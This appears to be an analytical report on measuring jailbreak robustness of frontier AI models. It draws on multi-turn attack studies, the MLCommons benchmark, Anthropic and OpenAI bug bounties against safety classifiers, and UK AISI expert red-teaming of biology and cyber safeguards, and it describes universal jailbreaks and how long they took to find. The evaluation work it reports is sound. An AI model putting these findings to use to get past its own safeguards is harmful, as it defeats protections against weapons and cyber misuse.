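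In a single-turn test, the attacker sends one message and the grader judges the reply. In a multi-turn test, the attacker can rephrase after a refusal or approach the goal gradually over a conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) ran both kinds of test on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total.

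The two tests ranked the models differently. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against some of them.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

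Gemini 3 Pro resisted single-message jailbreaks better than Nova 2 Lite but did far worse in conversations. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn jailbreak success rate of all 15 models, yet someone who chose a model by its single-turn rate would have rejected it. The single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models.

The study also includes pairs of older and newer models from the same developer. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the jailbreak success rate fell from 4.7% to 2.7% for single-turn attacks but rose from 23.5% to 24.7% for multi-turn attacks. If each model faced about a fifteenth of the multi-turn attacks, each multi-turn figure has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the rise could easily be chance. The single-turn improvement is too large to be chance alone. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to be better at refusing isolated harmful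 messages but no better at resisting a persistent attacker.

Changes between releases are easy to overread. The multi-turn jailbreak success rate for Anthropic's models rose from 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 16.2% for Opus 4.6. That difference is barely statistically significant even if every attack is treated as independent. The attacks came in conversations averaging nearly five attacks each, and attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. If so, the uncertainty is larger, and the apparent decline in robustness may not be real.

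Turning on reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn jailbreak success rate by about half. That 45-point difference is larger than the gap between any older and newer model from one developer in the study. If a tester used the default setting for one release and the reasoning setting for the next, the change of setting could outweigh any difference between the releases themselves.

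Conley and Chang also give a reason to doubt improvements on fixed, single-turn tests in general. They cite a 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores against fixed attacks tend to rise with a model's general capability, while scores against adaptive attacks rise with it much less. A falling jailbreak success rate on single-turn tests may partly reflect newer models' better understanding of requests. This is compatible with Davies's view that company investment explains most of the improvement his team has seen, because his team measures long attacks by experts.

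Conley and Chang describe their study as a snapshot of base models without the filters added to finished products. In an interview for Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said that such guardrails reduce risk without eliminating it, and that the base model "sets the floor" for any product built on it. Added layers do leave some risk, but Anthropic's classifier result suggests that they can bring a system's attack success rate far below that of the bare model. The study's overall rates are also a poor guide to the harms that misuse rules target. Hate speech and profanity were among the kinds of content with the highest single-turn success rates, and each model usually faced only five multi-turn attacks per topic.

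### What MLCommons measures

Comparisons would be easier if everyone used the same test. MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, published a draft of one in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe how it works. They send a model 1,200 harmful requests covering 12 kinds of hazard, and a grader labels each answer as safe or not. Software then rewrites every request with a range of known jailbreak tactics, and the same grader labels the new answers. They call the difference the Resilience Gap:

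$$\text{gap} = \text{safe share without attack} - \text{safe share under attack}$$

Across 39 open-weight text models, the average share of safe responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. Every model scored lower, and 35 dropped at least one grade on a five-level scale.

According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, using one grader for the tests with and without attacks isolates the effect of the attacks. That works only if the grader makes the same mistakes on both kinds of answer. Goel and colleagues checked it against 921 human-labelled items and rewritten versions of them. It missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. With those error rates, it would have flagged at least 29.7% of answers in the test without attacks. It flagged only about 20%, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers there than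 in the check.

Some of the gap may therefore be grader error. If the grader's error rates in the check also applied to answers given under attack, the true unsafe share would be about 19% by Chouldechova and colleagues' formula, not the measured 40%. This estimate is rough because the answers in the main test may have differed from those in the check. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the grader is less accurate than they would accept for a full release. They grade each model against a reference model partly to compensate, which helps to the extent that the grader makes similar mistakes on both.

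The gap can also shrink when a new model is no harder to jailbreak but is worse at refusing plain harmful requests. Suppose a model gives safe answers 90% of the time without attack and 65% under attack, and its successor scores 75% and 65%. The gap falls from 25 points to 10. Anyone using the benchmark to compare releases should therefore look at the share of safe answers under attack as well as the gap, both of which MLCommons reports.

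The choice of tactics also affects the result. Goel and colleagues found that a few tactics accounted for most of the effect, while the weakest had almost none. The score gives every tactic equal weight, so adding several weak ones to a later edition would make every model look more robust. The text test also uses only single-turn attacks, which the Cisco results suggest is a serious limitation.

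Nobody outside the project can yet use the benchmark to track a particular model, because MLCommons removed the models' names from the draft results. It had planned a full version with public leaderboards for early 2026, but in June 2026 its results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, still showed the anonymous draft results.

In February, MLCommons (2026) published a method paper that attributes the difficulty of repeating jailbreak tests to informal collections of attacks, inconsistent coverage and labels that can change from one tester to another. Two organisations may both say that they tested for jailbreaks when they used different sets of attacks. The paper proposes sorting single-turn attacks by how they manipulate a model, with each attack in exactly one category, and documenting how testers generate each prompt so that others can reproduce it. It also recommends checking the grader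 separately on each family of attacks, because a grader can perform acceptably on average and still fail on one family.

This would make it much clearer whether two tests are the same. It would not by itself produce a trend, because MLCommons also plans to revise the categories as new attacks appear, and each revision changes the test. The February publication describes a method but reports no new scores.

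### Which comparisons are sound

A comparison between two releases is sound when one tester tests both with the same requests, number of tries, kind of attacker and grader, and checks the grader on answers from each model. Both models also need comparable settings and the same layers of safeguards, unless the tester is measuring the effect of a change in those layers. Even a sound comparison measures resistance only to the attacks tested, not to attacks invented later.

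By this standard, OpenAI's comparisons within a single table are reasonable evidence about how its bare models handle known attacks. Cisco's comparisons of paired models are similar evidence from an outside tester, with the advantage of including attackers who adapt. Figures from different cards are comparable only if the developer states that the test and grader were the same. Rates from different developers are even harder to compare, because each developer chooses its own requests and defines success in its own way.

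If testers saved every answer, they could regrade the old ones when a better grader becomes available and put the whole series on one scale. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most errors of this kind are otherwise hard to correct afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the success rate rises with the number of tries, which would let readers compare two tests at any number of tries that both cover.

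Saved answers can't help with safeguards that nobody tested at the time. Anyone can download an old open-weight model and run a new test on it, but only the developer could restore a commercial system with the classifiers and account monitoring it had on a given day. To judge the EU duties that began in August 2025, researchers would need tests of full deployed systems from before that date, recorded in enough detail to repeat now. None of the OpenAI, Cisco or MLCommons figures comes from such tests.

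## What have bug bounties against classifier safeguards shown?

Before the EU duties began in August 2025, Anthropic ran bug bounties in which outsiders looked for universal jailbreaks against models with their classifiers switched on. OpenAI has run a similar series since July 2025. The published results suggest that universal jailbreaks against these classifiers usually take a lot of work to find, and that Anthropic can now get this protection while refusing far fewer ordinary requests than it did at first. But too few of these jailbreaks have been found to show that they became rarer from one system to the next.

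### Anthropic's first two rounds

The table lists Anthropic's main rounds. The last column gives the company's own count of universal jailbreaks.

| Round | Model protected | Participants | Estimated hours | Questions | Top prize | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 183 active | Over 3,000 | 10 | $15,000 | 0 |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 339 | About 3,700 | 8 | $20,000 | 1 |
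| Invited round, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not given | Not given | Not given | $25,000 | Not given |
| Production-grade system, paper of January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | 1,736 | 8 | $35,000 | 0 |
| Standing programme, as of March 2026 | Latest model | Not given | Not given | Not given | $35,000 | Not given |

For the first round, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. They counted 183 as active, meaning each had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To win the top prize, a participant had to get answers to all ten with a single jailbreak, each with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer.

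No participant succeeded, though nine of the 113 reports submitted got more than six answers at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report got more than five. The researchers still paid out $95,000 because rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

One report that looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker would not care which part had failed. The round therefore produced no universal jailbreaks of the classifier, but one of the whole system.

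The figure of 3,000 hours is conservative, since the researchers' mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They estimated the time from usage logs, calibrated against the hours participants reported. If participants exaggerated their hours, all of these figures are too high.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a consumer product nearly useless. Its good result shows what a very strict classifier can do, but is little evidence of how well a classifier that is practical to deploy would work.

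Anthropic's best-known figure, the fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, comes from a different system from the one attacked in the bounty. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by computer and tried them on a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without new classifiers for chemical weapons. The researchers had first removed prompts that failed even against an unrestricted model, which raised the success rate without classifiers. When they replayed a sample of prompts from the bounty, only about 14% succeeded without classifiers, and 0.5% with them. The classifiers cut the success rate at least nineteenfold in both tests, but the rate without them was six times higher for the generated prompts than for the bounty prompts, so neither 86% nor 4.4% can serve as a baseline for later systems.

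In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a classifier-protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in order. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

No team passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged one team's jailbreak universal. It called another team's borderline, partly because the attacker had to feed in parts of the answer to the last question. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that the other two teams used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total.

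Two features made the demonstration easier than a real attack. Participants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have patched them on a live product.

The 339 participants are only those who passed at least one question. Anthropic also reports that 13,960 users tried the demonstration, for a total of more than 10,000 hours. Many of them probably typed a few messages out of curiosity, so the smaller hours figure is a better measure of serious effort, but it leaves out anyone who worked hard and failed at the first question.

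### What the 1,700 hours cover

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened an invitation-only round on classifiers it had not yet released. The round ended on 18 May, and four days later the company moved participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. Its announcement gives no results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) probably includes some of them, because it reports tests of one system that protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two that protected Opus 4. It doesn't specify which rounds the data came from.

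The comparison covers four systems. A jailbreak is "high-risk" if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The category therefore includes universal jailbreaks and those that fall just short of being universal.

| System | Model protected | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused |
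|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The 1,736 hours cover only the system in the last row, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues do not give total hours for the other three systems. People had found five universal jailbreaks in the first two systems. The four against the last-generation system took their finders 27 hours on average, by their own reports, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

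The zero for the two-stage system also needs a qualification. Cunningham and colleagues say that no single jailbreak answered every question in about as much detail as an unrestricted model, but for the other systems they count jailbreaks that reached half that detail. More importantly, expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks against the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore miss jailbreaks that others are able to find, even after more than half a million queries.

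The production-grade system had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but that rate is based on a single jailbreak. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million queries, which includes the rates of all three other systems. Testers found no universal jailbreaks in the production-grade system and four in the last-generation system, but this is also weak evidence that the production-grade system is harder to break. If the two were equally easy to break, all four would still have turned up in the last-generation system's test, which was larger, about 37% of the time.

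The newer systems combined give somewhat better evidence, with 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If the underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the newer systems' favour about 4% of the time. That suggests a real improvement, though a smaller one if several of the 13 came from one person reusing one idea.

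Cunningham and colleagues also changed the conditions for the two-stage and production-grade tests. They replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. They increased rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for attacks that answered fewer questions. The samples should have helped attackers, while the lower rewards could have discouraged people from submitting near misses. The counts don't show which effect was larger.

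These jailbreaks also tend to make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions, with and without two attacks of the kind that had beaten the last-generation classifiers. It answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% with one of the attacks, and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get poor advice. The gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find others that reduce accuracy less.

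### Fewer refusals

Anthropic also claims that its safeguards now get in the way of ordinary users less often, with refusals down 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the percentage-point increase in refusals when Sharma and colleagues added classifiers, which was 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of traffic that the new system flagged during December 2025, when it ran in the background on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

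Cunningham and colleagues put the refusal rate of their last-generation system at 0.073%. The production-grade system's rate is about a third lower, though slightly higher than the rates of the two systems before it. It uses only 3.5% as much computation as the last-generation system.

The 2024 prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic and the production-grade system refuses 0.05%, yet by Anthropic's count participants found no universal jailbreak in either. The tests differed too much to prove that the two systems are equally robust. Even so, the result is probably the clearest progress in the series, because a developer is far more likely to keep a safeguard running if it costs little to run and rarely annoys customers.

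Jailbreak counts can miss an improvement. If a developer uses better technology to reduce refusals and keeps robustness the same, the number of successful jailbreaks won't change.

### OpenAI's rounds

OpenAI's bounties cover biological risks, and the first two also covered chemical ones.

| Model in scope | Timing | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Testing from 29 July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
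| GPT-5 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, in Codex Desktop only | Applications from 23 April 2026; testing to 27 July 2026 | 5 | $25,000, then $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | From July 2026, ongoing | Not given | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered its top prize for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten-question format and the prizes but also required that the attack not set off moderation. That makes the task harder and more realistic, since a real attacker would want to avoid a ban.

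OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) then made the challenge easier by asking for five answers instead of ten. It covered the model only in Codex Desktop, the company's coding application. If a jailbreak had an independent 80% chance of getting each answer, for example, it would get all five about 33% of the time but all ten only about 11% of the time. The choice of questions also affects the difficulty. In Anthropic's first round, more than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included an answer to the hardest.

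In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme and doubled the prize for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It might have done this because nobody had claimed the original prize, but it doesn't say so.

None of the four announcements gives the number of participants, the hours they spent or a result. Outsiders can use the announcements to follow changes in the rules, but they can't calculate the rate at which participants found bugs. OpenAI also covers the bounty programme in the biological and chemical capabilities section of its GPT-5.5 system card.

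Bounty counts exclude jailbreaks that people find outside the bounties. Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, some of which led to fixes. The public bounties on those models began after much of this work. A bounty should turn up fewer jailbreaks in a system that government experts have already helped to patch than in an untested one, whatever the quality of the original safeguards.

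More of the search for jailbreaks is now automated. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Nobody has published a way to convert GPU hours into hours of human work, so this figure can't be compared with the hours people spent in earlier bounties. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. Outsiders can't check that claim against the bounty evidence without knowing how many hours people spent and how many jailbreaks they found in bounties for both models.

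### How much zero finds can prove

Suppose that participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that they find none in $T$ hours is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

If the rate were high, zero finds would be very unlikely. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance of finding none is only 5%, which gives

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

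Based on 3,000 hours of testing, the upper limit for the prototype is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Using the mean estimate of 4,720 hours instead lowers the limit to about 0.6 per 1,000 hours. The limit for the newer, production-grade system is higher, at about 1.7 per 1,000 hours, only because people spent less time attacking it (1,736 hours).

Participants in the demonstration found one in about 3,700 hours, or 0.27 per 1,000 hours, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 1.5. If the prototype and the production-grade system both had a true rate of 0.27, there would still be about a 28% chance that participants would find none in either test, given that the tests lasted 3,000 and 1,736 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system's rate was below 0.27, participants would have to spend about 11,000 hours without finding one.

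Small changes in what counts as a find affect the results as much as any change between systems. Counting the bug in the first round gives the prototype one find instead of zero. The demonstration's rate rises to about 1.1 per 1,000 hours, four times the official figure, if everyone who got all eight answers is counted.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. In the demonstration, all four teams that passed did so in the last two days. They had presumably learned from their failures, so an hour of work on the seventh day was more likely to lead to a pass than an hour on the first.

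The same problem arises when hours are added across people. The 339 participants spent about 11 hours each on average, and the 183 in the first round spent about 16 by the cautious estimate. People who found jailbreaks later needed an average of 27 hours for one system and 100 for another. If a jailbreak takes one person 30 hours of connected work, 183 people who each stop after 16 hours will find nothing, even though their combined time is nearly 3,000 hours. A few people probably contributed most of the hours, but Anthropic's totals don't show how many worked long enough to have a good chance of finding a jailbreak. Total bounty hours are therefore not the same measure as the expert hours that the UK AI Security Institute reports.

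The timing of these tests makes it even harder to judge the EU rules from such small numbers. The prototype, the demonstration and the May 2025 round all came before the duties applied in August 2025, and the production-grade system protected a model released afterwards. A comparison therefore has at most a handful of universal jailbreaks before that date and none after it. That result is compatible with the rules having a strong effect or no effect, and even with a modest decline in robustness.

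### Prizes and the people they attract

How many vulnerabilities participants find depends on who takes part. Anthropic chose participants in its first programme for their experience, available time and ethical judgement, while anyone could join the demonstration. It then invited people from the first programme to the May 2025 round. Returning participants know how the classifiers behave, so finding no vulnerabilities in a later round may be more impressive than finding none in an earlier one. But it may be less impressive if the best participants lose interest and leave.

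The prizes were low for professional work. At the demonstration's rate of one find per 3,700 hours, a $20,000 prize works out to about $5 per hour of effort across all participants. Someone who won $35,000 after 100 hours would earn $350 an hour, but nobody knows in advance that 100 hours will be enough. Curiosity, reputation or concern about safety probably motivated many participants as much as money did. A criminal group or a government with a specific goal might spend far more.

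Anthropic's top prize rose from $15,000 to $35,000 in less than two years, and OpenAI's doubled in one year. These increases don't by themselves show that the safeguards got stronger. A higher prize would indicate a stronger safeguard if many skilled people competed freely for it and nobody claimed it, since a jailbreak would then probably take more work than the prize was worth. But OpenAI and Anthropic choose who may enter and decide what qualifies, and in several rounds OpenAI offered the top prize only to the first winner.

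A developer may also raise a prize because a jailbreak of the new model would do more harm, or because it needs to compete for researchers' time. For example, OpenAI's separate programme for ordinary security flaws has raised its top payout to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Hale (2026), in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, links the increase to growing worry about AI attacks. That worry is a reason to look harder for flaws, but it isn't evidence that they have become more difficult to find.

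If a higher prize attracts more skill and effort, a round with no successful attacks should be stronger evidence of robustness at $50,000 than at $25,000. More successful attacks at the higher prize could simply mean that better attackers took part.

### Finds that nobody reports

A bounty counts only the jailbreaks that people submit and the developer accepts. If half of all finders did not submit their jailbreaks, the limit of 1.7 per 1,000 hours for the production-grade system would double to about 3.5. Reports could also fall because fewer finders were willing to submit.

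People outside the programmes hold working jailbreaks. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026), writing for the security vendor 0DIN, reports that 11 of the vendor's existing jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5 on the first day. The vendor had counted 130 on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. The figure of 11 is a minimum because the government's suspension of Fable 5 interrupted the tests, so the drop may overstate the progress. The count also covers jailbreaks in general, and most or all of them may have been too narrow to qualify for a bounty.

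Most other developers have no bounty record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (August 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google's reason is that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and refers researchers to its private campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). Researchers studying misuse rules therefore can't use bounties to compare most regulated developers.

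### The dispute over non-disclosure terms

OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their bug bounties to sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose jailbreaks, even fixed ones, or anything about the questions, classifiers and models.

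There are good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons could help an attacker until the developer blocks it, and perhaps longer if it also works on other models. If the questions became public, a developer could train its classifiers specifically to block them, and later rounds would measure little more than whether the classifiers block those questions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the first reason but argue that the agreements go much further than it requires. They object that a researcher may not be free to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, or to tell a government. Since the developers also grade submissions by rules that outsiders can't see, nobody else can check a claim that a system withstood the attacks. The developers have a motive to grade strictly because a successful universal jailbreak is bad publicity.

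Anthropic has disclosed failures, at least in the rounds it has described in detail. It announced the universal jailbreak in its demonstration within days and explained why it excluded the others. Its researchers also published the five found against earlier systems and admitted that outside experts had broken a system that survived the bounty. But the company chose what to publish, and if a developer reported only its successful defences, its published results would improve even if its safeguards did not.

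Non-disclosure terms may also keep skilled people away, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer weak evidence for this. They rely mostly on critical comments on the forum Hacker News about the GPT-5.5 round, including one from a user with relevant interests who was reluctant to sign. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the problem well but has a professional interest in how testing is organised.

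After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks that anyone can use without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with the company, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why the cyber scheme is more open than the one for biology. The programme's launch date is consistent with this, but a company might also judge that publishing a biological jailbreak is more dangerous.

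They want developers to publish their grading criteria and to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would collect jailbreak reports, grade them by one standard and tell every affected company. It would also publish how frequent and severe jailbreaks were in each model and how long fixes took. Interpreting these counts would still require a measure of how much effort went into finding jailbreaks, because a popular model will attract more reports than an obscure one.

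OpenAI could publish a usable series without anyone having to reveal a technique. For each round, it could report the number of active participants, how their hours were distributed, the success criterion and how many people met it. Its ChatGPT agent round began four days before the EU duties applied, and its GPT-5 round began about six weeks after they did, with the same number of questions and the same prizes. With those figures, the two rounds would be among the most closely matched before-and-after comparisons available for any deployed system, though two rounds would not be enough to establish whether the rules worked.

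## Has finding a universal jailbreak become more work for expert red teams?

Bounty totals add up the time of many people, most of whom find nothing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. When it compared two systems' biology safeguards, that time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The results from 2026 mostly concern cyber safeguards, where AISI's experts still needed only hours. These results differ too much from the earlier tests to show whether the trend has continued.

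AISI has broken every system in its tests, so a pass-or-fail mark would be the same for all of them. Measuring the hours needed to break each system shows the difference between one that falls to a trick copied from the internet and one that takes a specialist a day. These hours also fit directly into Clymer and colleagues' risk model.

### AISI's two biology tests

AISI compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert attacked each one with requests for help with biological misuse. On the first system, the expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the second, the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak. This took over seven hours, which AISI rounds to about 40 times as long. The two attacks performed similarly.

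The 10 minutes don't include the work of discovering the public weakness. AISI doesn't report how long a new attack on the first system would have taken, and it could have been 20 minutes or seven hours. Part of the fortyfold difference may therefore exist because the second developer had blocked publicly known attacks. Blocking them probably helps a lot against novices, who depend on them, and less against specialists who can invent new ones.

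AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of the same work, calls the result a "40x increase". That wording suggests one thing changing over time, but the two systems may have come from different developers. Davies says in his talk that the latest models take his team from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the company, which is a tenfold gap among current models. If AISI's first system came from a company with weak safeguards and its second from one with strong safeguards, a tenfold gap between the companies would leave only a fourfold improvement over the six months.

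Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose both systems were equally hard to break, and the expert's chance of success in the next minute was always the same. The chance that one search takes at least $r$ times as long as the other is then

$$P = \frac{2}{1+r}$$

For $r = 42$ this is about 5%, so luck would be an unlikely explanation if AISI had picked the pair at random. But AISI chose which pair to show, and if it had attacked 20 equally hard systems, the slowest search would more likely than not have taken over 42 times as long as the quickest. The better argument against luck is that several companies strengthened their safeguards in the meantime. AISI lists new safety training, real-time monitors, and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks.

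The comparison is good evidence that finding a universal jailbreak for at least one leading system had come to take a specialist most of a working day. But one pair of systems can't establish a growth rate or justify expecting another fortyfold rise, which would have brought the time to about 280 hours for a system released six months later.

It also provides little evidence about the EU rules. AISI's analysis covers models released up to October 2025, so the first system came out by about April 2025, before the EU duties applied in August. The second could have come out before or after they applied.

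### Differences between companies, subjects and kinds of access

AISI also timed searches for universal jailbreaks across companies, subjects and kinds of access. Davies gives approximate times for what appear to be the same comparisons.

| What differs | Better defended | Less well defended |
|---|---|---|
| Company (recent models, biological misuse) | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |
| Subject (same model) | Biological misuse: about 5 hours | Other harmful requests: about 10 minutes |
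| Access | Well-defended closed models: hours | Open-weight models: very fast, no exact time |

AISI attributes the gap between companies to investment and to each company's choice of which systems get its most advanced safeguards. One company can therefore sell a well-protected system and a poorly protected one at the same time. If a researcher tests a company's flagship model one year and a cheaper model the next, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak could fall even though the company hasn't weakened any safeguards.

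The gap between subjects is thirtyfold within a single model, almost as large as the gap between AISI's two systems. A monitor built to catch biology requests may do nothing about other kinds. AISI adds that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because the developer can block more of it without annoying honest users. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 fit this pattern. On sets of difficult cases, its monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so this is only rough support.

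A researcher judging the EU Code would therefore need separate series for weapons and for cyberattacks. If AISI had published only one set of times, readers would have seen rapid progress in the biology times but might have seen hardly any in the times for other requests.

Even within one subject, some requests may not require a universal jailbreak. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar result from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that sent the model requests it should refuse. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user making one of the other 17% of requests would not need to spend any time getting past Astra's safeguards, although SecureBio noted in its earlier test of Sol that such answers vary a lot in how risky they are.

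Developers can't patch open-weight models after release, so their remaining option is to make the model itself less useful for harm. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, though further training might undo it. Closed models can have a similar weakness if the developer lets customers fine-tune them or use an interface without some of the usual safeguards. The time it takes to find a universal jailbreak in the ordinary chat product doesn't apply to those routes.

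### Cyber tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* on 23 April 2026. AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. The Decoder reports that it took them six hours to develop.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying whether the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the safeguards before those updates. The same experts may have needed much longer to break the final version, or they may have needed only minutes.

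The six hours for cyberattacks can't be soundly compared with either of the earlier figures. The seven hours were for biology, a different subject, so the similar times don't show that progress had stopped. Nor can we infer a 36-fold improvement from the 10 minutes that Davies gives for requests outside biology, because those requests may not have included cyberattacks.

OpenAI confirms in its GPT-5.6 system card that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. AISI often developed these jailbreaks "within hours", but OpenAI gives no exact times. After each round, OpenAI tried to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

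AISI's testers had live feedback from the classifiers, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and access to the reasoning of the model that enforces it. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need more hours than the testers did, though nobody has published a figure for how many more.

The jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, judging by its scores on public benchmarks. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attacks on Anthropic's biology classifiers cut the model's accuracy on science questions by a third or more. A few hours' work on GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards may therefore have gained an attacker more than the same time spent on biology safeguards, and a table of hours alone would not show this difference.

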